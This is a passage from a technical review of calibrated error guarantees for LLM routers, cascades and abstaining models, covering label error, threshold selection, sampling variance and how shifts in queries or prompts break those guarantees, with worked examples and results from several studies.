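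The direction of the label errors matters because missed failures make the measured failure rate too low. If the labels miss one failure in five and never flag a good answer, a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 6.25%. More calibration data does not correct this, because the new labels contain the same error. Labels from a judge model have the same weakness.

Human labels are not exact either. Jung and colleagues collected three to five annotations for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on comparisons that their system judged, and 82% did on those it did not judge. With so few annotators, a different group could produce a different majority.

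A loss can also be defined to exclude some wrong answers. Sun and colleagues limit only accepted errors, which are wrong answers that a stage of the cascade accepts. If every stage rejects, the cascade returns the most confident answer it has already generated, and the measured risk excludes any error in that answer. On MMLU, a variant of their cascade answered 13.3% of test questions incorrectly. Accepted errors accounted for 9.3% of the questions, but users would also receive the wrong answers to the other 4%.

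### A procedure that the proof covers

A proof applies only to the selection procedure it describes. Guo and colleagues state that, at each tier, the probability of accepting an inadequate answer is at most 5%. To set the threshold, they take the adequate answers and find the uncertainty level that about 95% of them fall below. This limits how often the system passes an adequate answer up to the next tier, but it does not by itself limit how often the system accepts an inadequate one. Suppose a model answers 20% of queries inadequately and its uncertainty is no higher on those queries. The system then accepts about 95% of the inadequate answers too, which is about 19% of all queries.

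Guo and colleagues measured a violation rate of 4.2% (95% interval, 2.5% to 6.6%), which suggests that their uncertainty score separated good answers from bad ones. They recommend these thresholds only as a starting point, with monitoring in production.

A more common shortcut is to measure several routers on held-out data and deploy the cheapest one that meets the limit. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, tested this on RouterBench, a collection of recorded model answers and costs. They used 19 task families, 12 of them from MMLU, and split each at random 20 times. They used one fifth of the data to build a menu of routers, one fifth to audit them, and the rest to test the chosen one. Because the splits were random, the audit and test queries came from the same source.

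These routers could decline to answer a query. Each contract set a ceiling on the error rate among answered queries (30%, 50% or 70%) and a floor on the share of queries answered (40% or 60%). In 91.82% of cases, at least one router passed the audit, and the rule deployed the cheapest one that passed. In 32.22% of those deployments, the router broke the contract on the test data.

| Rule for choosing a router | Deployed | Broke the contract, among those deployed |
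|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes the audit | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| Router chosen on separate data, then audited | 63.00% | 21.08% |
| Audit with a 5-point safety margin | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| Audit with a 10-point safety margin | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% |
| Learn then Test with Holm correction | 78.38% | 0.12% |

Sampling error explains much of this. Suppose a router's true error rate is 31%, the ceiling is 30%, and the audit contains 400 answered queries. The router would pass about 35% of the time. Among ten such routers with independent results, the chance that at least one passes would be nearly 99%. Real routers are tested on the same audit queries, so the chance is lower, but testing more routers still makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes. Choosing by cost raises the risk further, because the cheapest routers tend to be closest to the limits.

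Choosing the router on separate data removes the repeated attempts, but the audit still makes no allowance for sampling error.

The 32.22% includes breaches that don't concern risk. Across all cases, 16.64% broke only the floor on answered queries, 10.83% broke only the error ceiling and 2.15% broke both. Breaches were typically small, with a median of 1.94 percentage points and a mean of 3.15. Some routers probably met the contract but failed because of noise in the test data, since a router exactly at a limit would fail about half of such tests.

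MARC-P, the main method that Hu and colleagues propose, resamples the audit data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each router's results. A router qualifies if, after adjusting for that uncertainty, its error rate and its share of answered queries both beat the contract's requirements by at least 5 points. Among qualifying routers within 25% of the lowest cost, MARC-P picks the one with the largest margin. It has no finite-sample guarantee, and simply requiring a 10-point margin worked nearly as well.

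Learn then Test does have such a guarantee. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with δ divided by the number of tests, the second with δ divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Hu and colleagues allowed a 10% failure probability, so the observed 0.12% is far below the limit. The trade-off was that Learn then Test deployed no router in more than a fifth of cases and, where both methods deployed one, chose more expensive routers than MARC-P did.

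The pattern was similar for routers that had learned to choose a model from the query text. Over ten datasets, the cheapest router that passed its audit broke the contract in 334 of 983 deployments. Routers chosen with Learn then Test broke it in only 2 of 616, but that method deployed a router in only about half of all cases. Under the strictest contract, which allowed an error rate of at most 30% and required answers to at least 60% of queries, it deployed a router in 21% of cases. Even a 30% limit is loose compared with the 5% that an operator might want.

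More audit data helps. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues enlarged the audit from 10% to 40% of each dataset. With a 5-point margin, the share of all cases in which a router was deployed and then broke its contract fell from 10.73% to 3.16%.

### How much calibrations vary

Under a guarantee on expected risk, nearly half of all calibrations can end up above α. The earlier example, with 999 calibration queries and α at 5%, shows why. Let t* be the threshold at which the true whole-traffic risk is exactly 5%. Conformal risk control accepts t* if at most 49 calibration queries fail there. On average 49.95 would fail, and the probability of 49 or fewer is about 48%. Whenever that happens, the search continues past t* to a looser threshold, and the true risk ends up above 5%. (This assumes independent draws, a fine list of thresholds and a cheap model that could not safely take all the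 traffic.)

This probability is 44% with 99 calibration queries and approaches 50% as the calibration set grows, but the excess gets smaller. The chance that the true risk is above 6% falls from 28% with 99 queries to 8% with 999.

Chen and Li encountered this with a single model that solves mathematics problems within a fixed output length and withholds answers it is unsure of. They set two limits on wrong answers, 6.5% and 10% of all problems. In their planned test, the 8-billion-parameter model exceeded both, giving wrong answers to 7.5% and 11.5%. When they later split the data again 5,000 times, the model exceeded both limits at once in 37.24% of the splits.

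The 37% figure counts only splits that exceeded both limits, so the share that exceeded any given limit must be at least as high. The wrong-answer rates at the two limits had a correlation of 0.83, because an unlucky split tends to affect both. If the rates are roughly bell-shaped, 37% is about what we would expect when each limit on its own fails in 45–50% of splits. Both this result and the failed original test are therefore consistent with a valid guarantee on expected risk.

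The 5,000 splits used an early uncertainty score based on the probability of the final answer. Chen and Li varied the size of the calibration set using a later score, based on the most surprising tokens in the written answer. With a 6.5% limit, the standard deviation of the measured wrong-answer rate was 2.57 percentage points with 50 calibration problems and 1.19 with 500. The average rate with 500 was 6.41%. Both standard deviations include noise from the test problems.

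Jung and colleagues compared the two approaches over 1,000 random splits with 500 calibration examples each. With a threshold chosen without allowing for sampling error, GPT-4 met a 90% agreement target on a summary dataset in 47.5% of runs and an 85% target on chatbot answers in 54.4%. Their own method, a cascade with a high-probability guarantee at δ = 10%, met the same targets in 90.8% and 91.0% of runs. It judged about as many comparisons as GPT-4 did with the simpler threshold.

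### Cascades change their own inputs

In a cascade, each later stage receives only the queries that earlier stages refused. Changing an early threshold therefore changes the mix of queries further along, even if the incoming traffic stays the same.

Suppose a router receives 1,000 queries, 600 easy and 400 hard. The second model answers 5% of easy queries and 20% of hard ones incorrectly, and accepts everything it receives. If the first stage accepts 300 easy queries, the second stage makes 95 errors on the remaining 700, or 13.6%, which is within an operator's 15% limit for that stage. If the operator then loosens the first threshold so that the first stage accepts all 600 easy queries, the second stage receives only hard ones and its error rate rises to 20%.

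Tightening the first threshold can also push the second stage over its limit if that limit applies to the stage's errors as a share of all queries. That share rises from 9.5% with the original threshold to 11% if the first stage accepts nothing, because the second model then also gets some of the easy queries wrong.

Jung and colleagues handle this by calibrating the judges in their cascade in order, from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They calibrate the first judge on the full calibration set, the second on the examples that the first declines, and the third on the examples that the second also declines. Each judge gets a third of δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays within α if each judge's error rate does.

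The proof has a small gap. It treats the filtered examples used to calibrate the second judge as a fresh sample, but those examples had already helped to choose the first threshold. The success rates of about 91% suggest that this had little effect.

### Avoiding the need for a monotone loss

Cascades can break the monotone-loss condition even when the loss counts only accepted errors, because a stricter first threshold can send a query that the first model answered correctly to a later model that gets it wrong. Conformal risk control therefore cannot safely tune an early threshold by choosing the loosest value that meets the risk limit.

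Sun and colleagues avoid the condition by freezing all the thresholds before the final check. They build candidate cascades on one set of 255 questions, choose among them on another set of 1,000, and then certify the chosen one on new data. Each stage k has a share α_k of the total limit, and the shares add up to α. A stage passes if

(errors accepted at stage k + 1) / (n_k + 1) ≤ α_k

where n_k is the number of certification questions for that stage. The cascade goes live only if every stage passes. Otherwise, the operator uses a fallback arranged in advance.

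The proof requires no comparison between thresholds. Let S be the sum of the n_k certification losses and the next query's loss. If we leave out any one of these n_k + 1 losses and run the check on the rest, the check adds 1 in place of the missing loss. Since that loss is at most 1, the check can pass only if S/(n_k + 1) ≤ α_k. Under exchangeability, the next query's loss is equally likely to be any of the n_k + 1 losses. Its expected loss, counting the loss as zero whenever the check fails, is therefore at most α_k. Adding these bounds across the stages gives α.

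Counting failed checks as zero weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose a stage has a share of 15% and 318 certification questions, but its true contribution to the risk is 16%. It passes the check about a quarter of the time, so the average that the theorem limits is only about 4%, even though the stage exceeds its share every time it is deployed.

Sun and colleagues use separate certification sets of 318, 318 and 384 questions for the three stages. The sets must be separate from the data used to build and choose the cascade, but the proof does not require them to be separate from each other. Using one shared set of all 1,020 questions would check each stage more precisely.

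Sun and colleagues' main comparison uses a limit of α = 45%, where both their method and a simpler rival pass on all three benchmarks. This limit is very loose, since the smallest model alone got only 25.3% of the MMLU test questions wrong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers a limit fixed before certification, not one chosen after seeing which limits pass.

### Which assumptions an operator can check

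| Assumption | How it fails in deployment | Whether an operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration queries are exchangeable with later ones | Traffic changes, or staff label an unusual selection of queries | Partly. A comparison of old and new queries can reveal a difference but cannot prove that none exists |
| Draws are independent, where the proof uses the binomial distribution | Many labelled queries come from the same conversation or customer | Mostly, from user and conversation records |
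| Models, prompts, settings and router stay frozen | A supplier updates a model, or an engineer edits a prompt | Yes for the operator's own changes. Unannounced supplier changes require regular reruns of a fixed set of queries |
| Labels measure the failure that matters | An automatic score misses failures, or the loss leaves out fallback answers | Partly, by having people review a random sample of answers |
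| The loss is monotone, where the proof needs it | The loss counts every wrong final answer, or a cascade has an adjustable early threshold | Yes, from the definition of the loss, before collecting any data |
| The proof covers the way the operator chose the threshold and α | The operator deploys the cheapest setting that passes, or picks α after seeing the results | Yes, from the code and a record of what the operator tried |
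| Earlier stages of a cascade stay as they were during calibration | The operator adjusts one threshold and leaves the later ones alone | Yes, from configuration records |

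## How a change in the queries changes the risk

When the mix of queries changes, a router can exceed a limit on routed risk and still meet the same limit on whole-traffic risk. How much each risk changes depends on which queries become more common, how often the router sends them to the cheap model, and how often that model fails on them.

### One router, two mixes of traffic

Suppose the limit is α = 5% and every query is either easy or hard. The router sends 80% of easy queries to the cheap model, which fails on 2% of those. It also sends the cheap model 30% of hard queries, and 20% of those fail. During calibration, 90% of queries are easy, but later only 40% are. The models and the threshold stay the same, so this is a pure covariate shift. The table shows what happens to 10,000 queries under each mix.

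| | Queries | Sent to the cheap model | Failed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: easy | 9,000 | 7,200 | 144 |
| Before: hard | 1,000 | 300 | 60 |
| **Before: total** | 10,000 | 7,500 | 204 |
| After: easy | 4,000 | 3,200 | 64 |
| After: hard | 6,000 | 1,800 | 360 |
| **After: total** | 10,000 | 5,000 | 424 |

Whole-traffic risk rises from 2.04% to 4.24%, which is still within the limit, but routed risk rises from 2.72% to 8.48%, well above it. The routing rate falls from 75% to 50% because the router identifies many of the hard queries and sends them to the strong model. This limits the rise in whole-traffic risk, but hard queries still grow from 4% to 36% of what the cheap model receives, which raises routed risk.

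With these numbers, routed risk exceeds 5% once about 35% of the traffic is hard, while whole-traffic risk exceeds it at about 77%. Whole-traffic risk stays within the limit through such a large shift because it started below 2.5%. If the threshold had been calibrated for whole-traffic risk, that risk would normally start much closer to 5%, since conformal risk control sets the threshold so that risk is just below α. A far smaller shift would then break the limit.

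### Two limits that hold for any shift

An operator rarely knows the failure rate for each kind of query, but can still bound the new risk in two ways using only the old risk and a measure of how much the queries have changed. Both bounds apply to any loss between 0 and 1.

The first uses the total variation distance, d. This is the smallest share of the old traffic that one would have to replace to obtain the new mix. In the example, replacing half of all queries (easy ones with hard ones) is enough, so d = 50%. Each query taken out had a loss of at least 0 and each query put in has a loss of at most 1, so the average loss cannot rise by more than d:

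new risk ≤ old risk + d

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues prove a slightly more general version in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023). If the loss always lies between a and b, the risk changes by at most (b − a)·d.

The second limit uses the density ratio w(x), which is how much more common a query is after the shift than before it. For hard queries it is 60/10 = 6, and for easy ones 40/90 = 0.44. Angelopoulos and colleagues rewrite the new risk as an average over the old traffic, with each loss multiplied by its density ratio:

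new risk = E_old[w(x) · L]

If w(x) is never more than B, it follows that

new risk ≤ B · old risk

In the example, the whole-traffic risk is at most 2.04% + 50%, or about 52%, under the first limit and at most 6 × 2.04%, or 12.2%, under the second. The true risk is 4.24%.

Both limits are loose because they allow for the worst case of which queries fail. The first would be exact if every query removed had been handled without failure and every query added went to the cheap model and failed there. But the chance of going to the cheap model and failing there is 1.6% for an easy query and 6% for a hard one, so replacing half the traffic, easy queries with hard ones, adds only half the 4.4-point difference, or 2.2 points. The second limit would be exact if all the old failures had been on hard queries, which became six times as common, but 144 of the 204 were on easy queries, which became less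 common.

The routing rate can give a tighter limit than the first one. Whole-traffic risk can never exceed the routing rate, because a query sent to the strong model cannot fail at the cheap one. After the shift the routing rate is 50%, which the operator can read from the logs without labelling any queries.

Which limit is more useful depends on the shift. If 1% of the new traffic is of a kind that never occurred before, B is infinite and the second limit is useless, but under the first the risk can still rise by at most one percentage point. If many rare kinds of query double in frequency and the old risk was 0.5%, the new risk is at most 1% under the second limit, even if d is large.

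Neither limit depends on how the operator chose the threshold, so both apply to a calibrated router. If calibration keeps the old risk within α with probability 1 − δ, then with the same probability the new risk is at most α + d and at most B·α. After the example's shift, an operator who knew only that the old risk was at most 5% could guarantee no better than a new risk of at most 30%. An operator who expects a shift of known size can calibrate to a smaller α.

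### Routed risk is a ratio

Routed risk equals whole-traffic risk divided by the routing rate, and a shift can change either quantity. In the example, whole-traffic risk grew by a factor of 2.08 and the routing rate fell by a third, so routed risk grew by a factor of 3.12. The next table applies other shifts to the same starting traffic of 10,000 queries, of which 7,500 go to the cheap model and 204 of those fail.

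| Change in traffic | Whole-traffic risk | Routing rate | Routed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04% | 75% | 2.72% |
| 2,500 queries that the cheap model got right give way to 2,500 that go to the strong model | 2.04% | 50% | 4.08% |
| 220 queries that the cheap model got right give way to 220 that it gets wrong | 4.24% | 75% | 5.65% |
| A random 40% of the traffic gives way to queries that all go to the strong model | 1.22% | 45% | 2.72% |
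| The 2,500 queries that went to the strong model give way to 2,500 that go to the cheap model, which fails on 2% of them | 2.54% | 100% | 2.54% |

In the second row, the cheap model fails on as many queries as before but succeeds on fewer, so routed risk rises by half. In the last row, routed risk falls while whole-traffic risk rises. A shift like that could push whole-traffic risk above a set limit.

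The general limits also hold for routed risk when applied to the routed queries alone. Hard queries rose from 4% to 36% of routed queries, so the total variation distance is 32 points and the density ratio is 9. This ratio is the 6 for all traffic multiplied by 75/50, because the routing rate fell from 75% to 50%. The resulting limits on routed risk are 34.7% and 24.5%, compared with a true routed risk of 8.48%.

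Routed risk is most sensitive to a change in the queries when the router sends few of them to the cheap model. Suppose the router sends 200 of 10,000 queries to the cheap model and 6 of them fail, a routed risk of 3%. Then 100 of the queries that went to the strong model are replaced by queries that go to the cheap model and fail. Whole-traffic risk rises from 0.06% to 1.06%, while routed risk rises from 3% to 35% (106 of 300).

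*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends guarantees on expected risk to some losses that can rise as well as fall. One application is selective classification, where a model answers only some of its inputs. The theorem still assumes exchangeable data, so it does not solve the problem of shift.

### A guarantee for data that are not exchangeable

The limits above compare one old mix of queries with one new mix, but real calibration data may come from many weeks of changing traffic, with related queries close together. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that assumes nothing about how the queries are distributed or depend on each other. It bounds the probability that a prediction set misses the right answer, and Farinhas and colleagues extended it to any bounded monotone loss.

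The bound comes from changing one line of the earlier proof for conformal risk control. Let Z be the sequence of calibration queries followed by the new query, each with its outcome. Let Zⁱ be the same sequence with calibration query i and the new query swapped, and let d_i be the total variation distance between the distributions of Z and Zⁱ. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so every d_i is zero.

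The threshold t′ from that proof depends only on the average loss over all n + 1 queries, so swapping two of them does not change it. The loss is between 0 and 1, so the swap changes the expected loss in the last position by at most d_i:

E[L_{n+1}(t′)] ≤ E[L_i(t′)] + d_i

Averaging this inequality over all n + 1 queries gives α plus the average distance. As in the earlier proof, the expected loss at t̂ is no higher than at t′.

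Farinhas and colleagues also let the operator give each calibration query a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed without looking at the data. The calibration rule becomes

(w_1·L_1(t) + … + w_n·L_n(t) + 1) / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1) ≤ α

and the guarantee becomes

E[L(t̂)] ≤ α + (w_1·d_1 + … + w_n·d_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1)

The second term is the price of non-exchangeability. It is a weighted average of the distances, so a calibration query that resembles the new one adds little, and the operator can give a low weight to one that does not. With all weights equal to 1, the rule is ordinary conformal risk control, and the second inequality limits how far the ordinary guarantee can fail. (Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound that adds up the distances without averaging them. With 999 calibration queries, each only 0.001 away from the new one, it would allow the risk to rise by almost 100 points.)

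For independent queries, Barber and colleagues show that d_i is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of query i and the new query. In the easy/hard example, 2d − d² is 0.75, so the swap bound on expected risk is about 80%. This is looser than the 55% bound from adding d to α, because a swap changes two places in the sequence. Adding d to α therefore gives a better bound when the calibration queries are independent draws from one fixed mix and the new query is independent of them. The swap bound is useful when the calibration data drift or depend on each other.

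When queries drift gradually, giving older labels less weight is the natural choice. Suppose each labelled query counts 1% less than the one after it, so the weights are 0.99, 0.99² and so on, going back in time. If the distribution moves by at most ε per labelled query, Barber and colleagues' bound on the excess is 2ε/(1 − 0.99), which is 2 percentage points when ε is 0.0001. After a sudden change, the excess is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of labels collected since the change. This bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 labels and falls below 5 after about 300.

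The weights make calibration more cautious. They add up to at most 99 no matter how long the history is, so the rule is at least as strict as with 99 equally weighted queries.

Farinhas and colleagues tested these weights on simulated data, in a task where the system picks labels for each example and the loss is the share of correct labels it misses. The target loss was 20%. With two sudden changes in the data, the loss averaged 24.6% with the ordinary method and 19.6% with the weighted one. With gradual drift, it averaged 22.5% and 18.2%. When nothing changed, both methods stayed under the target, and the weighted one was a little more cautious. The ordinary method's excess of 4.6 points under sudden changes and 2.5 under drift is mild, but these simulations changed the link between inputs and labels in only a few fixed ways.

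The operator does not observe the distances in the bound directly and has to estimate them or assume that they are small. An added term can also be large relative to α when α is small. If α is 1%, an added term of one percentage point doubles the permitted risk.

### Why a larger calibration set does not help

More calibration data reduces sampling error, the difference between the measured risk and the true risk on the old traffic, but it does not make the new traffic any more like the old. In the easy/hard example, ten million calibration queries would give a very precise estimate of the 2.72% routed risk on the old traffic, but the risk after the shift would still be 8.48%.

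Without a shift, a larger calibration set only brings the expected risk under conformal risk control closer to α. In Barber and colleagues' bound with equal weights, the excess over α is close to the average distance between the calibration queries and the new one. Adding more queries from the old mix does not change that average.

A larger calibration set can leave less room for a shift in the queries. In the earlier binomial example, a threshold with 500 routed calibration queries passed only if its measured failure rate was 3.6% or lower. With 5,000 queries, it passes at up to about 4.6% (229 failures). If a later shift makes failures 1.5 times as common, the failure rate of a router that just passed rises to about 5.4% with the smaller set and 6.9% with the larger one. The smaller set's limit is lower to allow for sampling error, which also happens to offset part of the shift.

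Calibration data from the new mix helps. If half of the calibration queries came from it, the average distance would be half as large.

### Shifts that do no harm

For whole-traffic risk there is an exact formula for the effect of a shift. The density ratio averages 1 over the old traffic, so

new risk − old risk = Cov_old(w(x), L)

where Cov is the covariance. Risk rises when the queries that become more common are, on the whole, ones with an above-average chance of being routed and failing. It falls when they have a below-average chance. The same formula holds for routed risk if we look only at routed queries.

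A shift towards easy queries is harmless here. If all the traffic became easy, whole-traffic risk would fall to 1.6% and routed risk to 2%. The operator would only miss a chance to save more money by loosening the threshold.

Even a very large shift can leave the risk unchanged. Suppose the easy 90% of queries consists of arithmetic (85% of all traffic) and spelling (5%), and the cheap model handles both equally well. If arithmetic falls to 5% and spelling rises to 85%, the total variation distance is 80% and the density ratio for spelling is 17. The whole-traffic risk stays at 2.04%, although the general limits would allow it to reach 82% based on the total variation distance or 35% based on the density ratio.

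Barber and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reducing each query to the one number that calibration uses before measuring distance. For a limit on whole-traffic risk, that number is the router's score if the cheap model fails on the query, and is left blank if the model succeeds. Any two queries that the cheap model answers correctly are then treated as identical, whatever their subject. Suppose the cheap model would fail on at most 40% of all hard queries and a smaller share of all easy ones, including queries the router doesn't send to it. The distance between the two mixes then falls from 50 points to at most 20. But the operator needs labels to know which queries the cheap model fails on.

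Evidence that the data are not exchangeable is also a poor guide to how much harm results. In one of Barber and colleagues' examples, the probability of an outcome alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, where ε is small. With enough data, a test could detect almost with certainty that the order matters, but the excess error is at most 4ε, or 4 percentage points if ε is 1%. Without further assumptions, an operator can't tell in advance whether a violation of exchangeability will make the guarantee too optimistic or too cautious.

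### Shifts that the inputs do not show

A limit calculated from queries alone cannot account for concept shift. Suppose the mix is the original 90% easy queries, but a supplier's update raises the cheap model's failure rate on routed easy queries from 2% to 7%. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the router makes the same decisions because its score depends only on the query. The total variation distance between the old and new queries is zero and every density ratio is 1, so limits based on queries would allow no increase in risk. But whole-traffic risk rises from 2.04% to 5.64% and routed risk from 2.72% to 7.52%, so both exceed their 5% limits.

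The general limits still hold if the distance covers queries together with their outcomes, as it does in the theorems of Barber and colleagues and of Farinhas and colleagues. But measuring that distance requires labelled outcomes from after the change. Without them, the only upper limit on risk across all traffic is the routing rate, which is 75% here.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) notes that a shift may be sudden or gradual and may affect inputs, labels or both. It also mentions feedback loops, in which a system's decisions change the data it later receives. A router could cause one if users who get a poor answer from the cheap model rephrase their question and ask again.

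### When confidence becomes a poor guide

So far we have taken the failure rates within each group of queries as given. In a cascade, these rates depend on how well the first model's confidence score separates the queries it can answer from those it cannot. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when such a score is good enough and when it fails.

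For two models, they prove that the best rule passes query x to the strong model when

P(strong model right | x) − P(cheap model right | x) > c

where c is the cost of calling the strong model, expressed as a gain in accuracy. A confidence threshold uses only the second probability. It gives the same trade-off between accuracy and cost as the best rule if ranking queries by the cheap model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the strong model. This holds, for example, when the strong model is equally reliable on every query.

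A router's risk guarantee can fail when the queries change if the strong model is a specialist. Suppose the cheap model is right on 40% of both legal and medical questions, while the strong model is right on 95% of the legal ones and 30% of the medical ones. A confidence threshold applies the same cutoff to both subjects. If traffic moves towards medicine, the cascade sends more medical questions to a model that costs more and is less accurate on them, so its error rate rises. A loss like Uddin and Bauer's, which counts a failure only when the strong model would have been right, could fall at the same time.

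Noisy labels cause similar waste. If the labels for some queries are effectively random, the first model has low confidence on those queries and passes them to the second model, which does no better.

The third problem that Jitkrittum and colleagues identify is distribution shift. They trained a small and a larger image classifier on versions of CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, in which some classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50. They then tested both on data where all classes were equally common. The larger model was more accurate on the classes that were rare in training, so it was worth passing those images to it.

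A change in the mix of classes can make confidence misleading. If an image fits two classes equally well, but one class appeared ten times as often in training, a perfectly calibrated model would choose the more common class with 91% confidence. Once the classes are equally common, that choice is right only half the time, but a cascade with a 90% confidence threshold would still accept it. The same image now has a higher chance of failure, so this is a concept shift in the terms used here, even though it began as a change in how often each class appears.

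Jitkrittum and colleagues compared the confidence threshold with a small neural network that takes the first model's full list of class probabilities and predicts how much better the second model would do. With balanced training data, the network improved accuracy little or not at all. When 50 or 75 of the 100 classes were rare, it gave clearly higher accuracy for the same share of images passed to the second model. In another test, where the second model specialised in dogs but had also seen 8% of the other training images, the network fitted its training data well but did much worse on new images. The study tested only image classifiers, and it measured accuracy against the share of images passed on, with no calibrated limit on risk.

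## What happened when calibrated thresholds met shifted data

Much of the evidence about calibrated limits under shift comes from systems in which a single model either answers a query or abstains. Designers calibrate these systems like routers. The model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and the guarantee limits the error rate among its answers. Abstaining takes the place of sending the query to the strong model, so the error rate among answers corresponds to routed risk, and the share of queries answered to the routing rate.

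### A harder mix of questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when hard questions become more common. They used the 1,172 science questions of ARC-Challenge and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In each of 500 trials, they calibrated a threshold for the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, using a random half of the questions (about 586), and tested it on the other half. They set the threshold using a Clopper-Pearson bound with α = 10% and δ = 5%.

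They then divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's confidence. The calibration sets contained equal shares of each, but half of the test questions were hard and 17% were easy.

| Model | Average error rate, same mix | Trials above 10%, same mix | Average error rate, harder mix | Trials above 10%, harder mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 11% | 9.9% | 47% |
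| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 9% | 8.6% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.4% | 9% | 5.1% | 15% |

The average error rate stayed within 10% for all three models because the allowance for sampling error had kept it at least three percentage points below that limit before the shift. For Qwen, the shift raised the average to nearly 10%, so about half the trials exceeded the limit. A threshold calibrated only for expected risk would have had an average error rate close to 10% before the shift and probably above 10% after it.

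The shift hardly affected Gemma because it answered only 29% of the questions before the shift. These were the questions it was most confident about, so nearly all came from its easy third. When hard questions became more common, Gemma mostly abstained more often. Salem and colleagues also ran a version that defined difficulty by another model's confidence. Gemma then answered some hard questions, and 39% of its trials exceeded the limit, compared with 31% for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

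Even without a shift, 9% to 11% of trials exceeded the limit, about twice what δ allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the Clopper-Pearson bound being loose when there are few calibration questions, but a looser bound makes the threshold stricter, which should reduce violations. Two other causes are more likely. Their procedure takes the least strict threshold that passes, so it has the same flaw as Uddin and Bauer's search. Each measured error rate also comes from about 500 answers or fewer, so some trials would exceed the 10% limit by chance.

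With a separate threshold for each difficulty group, no trial exceeded 10% for Qwen or Llama in the original version of the test. Gemma still exceeded it in 11% of trials.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a similar pattern for structured output, such as a list of the people and places named in a text. For these lists, the loss is 0 if the output matches the correct list exactly and rises to 1 if nothing matches. Kotte set both α and δ to 10%. When Kotte made the test data harder by repeating the examples with above-median loss up to three times, the share of configurations whose average loss among released outputs exceeded 10% rose from 8% to 56%.

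In another test, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the last 40%. The fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 configurations (60%). Kotte calls this a temporal shift, but only the CoNLL-2003 news articles are in order of publication. TriviaQA is ordered by source document and MMLU by subject, so the test also includes changes of topic.

### A new prompt

Salem and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the ARC questions the same. They calibrated Qwen3-4B with a default template, then switched to a template in formal academic language or one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last column of the table shows the share answered multiplied by the error rate, which is equivalent to whole-traffic risk.

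| Template | Threshold | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Original | 86.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Formal | Original | 90.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Reasoning | Original | 67.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning | Recalibrated | 36.0% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

This is a concept shift because the questions were the same. With the reasoning template, the error rate among answers reached twice the limit, and the equivalent of whole-traffic risk also exceeded 10%. Comparing the old and new questions would have shown no difference, but an operator could have noticed that the share of questions the model answered had fallen by 20 percentage points.

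Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning template made the model less certain, even about questions it got right. That accounts for the extra abstentions but not for the errors, since lower confidence alone makes a fixed threshold harder to pass. The answers that still passed were wrong nearly three times as often as before, which suggests that confidence now predicted correctness less well.

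Recalibrating on questions asked with the new template brought the error rate back to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of questions, compared with 87% under the default template. In a router, a similar change would bring errors back within the limit but take away more than half of the cheap model's traffic, and with it much of the saving.

Risk stayed within α under the formal template because the template barely changed the model's behaviour and the original threshold left some margin. Recalibration did not change the results for that template.

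### A different dataset

The largest failures in Kotte's study came from calibrating on one dataset and testing on another. For extracting names, Kotte calibrated thresholds on news articles (CoNLL-2003) and tested them on social media posts (WNUT-17) or Wikipedia (Few-NERD). For question answering, he calibrated them on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and tested them on Google search questions (NQ Open). The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 3,610 examples, and the six models from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The average loss among released outputs exceeded 10% in 14 of the 16 transfers, and in the other two the system released almost nothing.

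The new tasks were very hard for these models. Without any abstention, their average loss would have been between 40% and 84%. Kotte shows how much a system in this position has to withhold. Let μ be the average loss if the system released every output, and let p be the share it actually releases. If the released outputs meet the limit, they contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld outputs have a loss of at most 1 each, so they contribute at most 1 − p. Therefore

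μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α)

If 84% of a system's outputs are failures (μ) and at most 10% of the outputs it releases may be failures (α), it can release at most 18% of its outputs, even with a score that identifies every failure. A limit on routed risk restricts a router in the same way. If the cheap model would fail on 84% of the new queries, the router can send it at most 18% of them under the same 10% limit.

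Much of this failure may have causes other than the shift. Kotte reports that at α = 10%, almost no threshold for extracting names or answering questions passed certification even on matched data, because the models' error rates were too high. Where no threshold passed, a system that strictly followed the guarantee would release nothing. Most of the 16 transferred thresholds therefore probably had no valid guarantee even before the shift. Some of the measured rates also seem to be based on very few outputs. For example, the largest model had an average loss of 100% among its released outputs on Few-NERD, although its average loss across all examples was 43%.

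Results were much better for thresholds that passed certification on matched data with α between 5% and 20%. The most successful of the three methods in Kotte's main comparison certified 80 of 716 thresholds, and none of the 80 exceeded its limit on the test data.

### Kotte's adaptive rule

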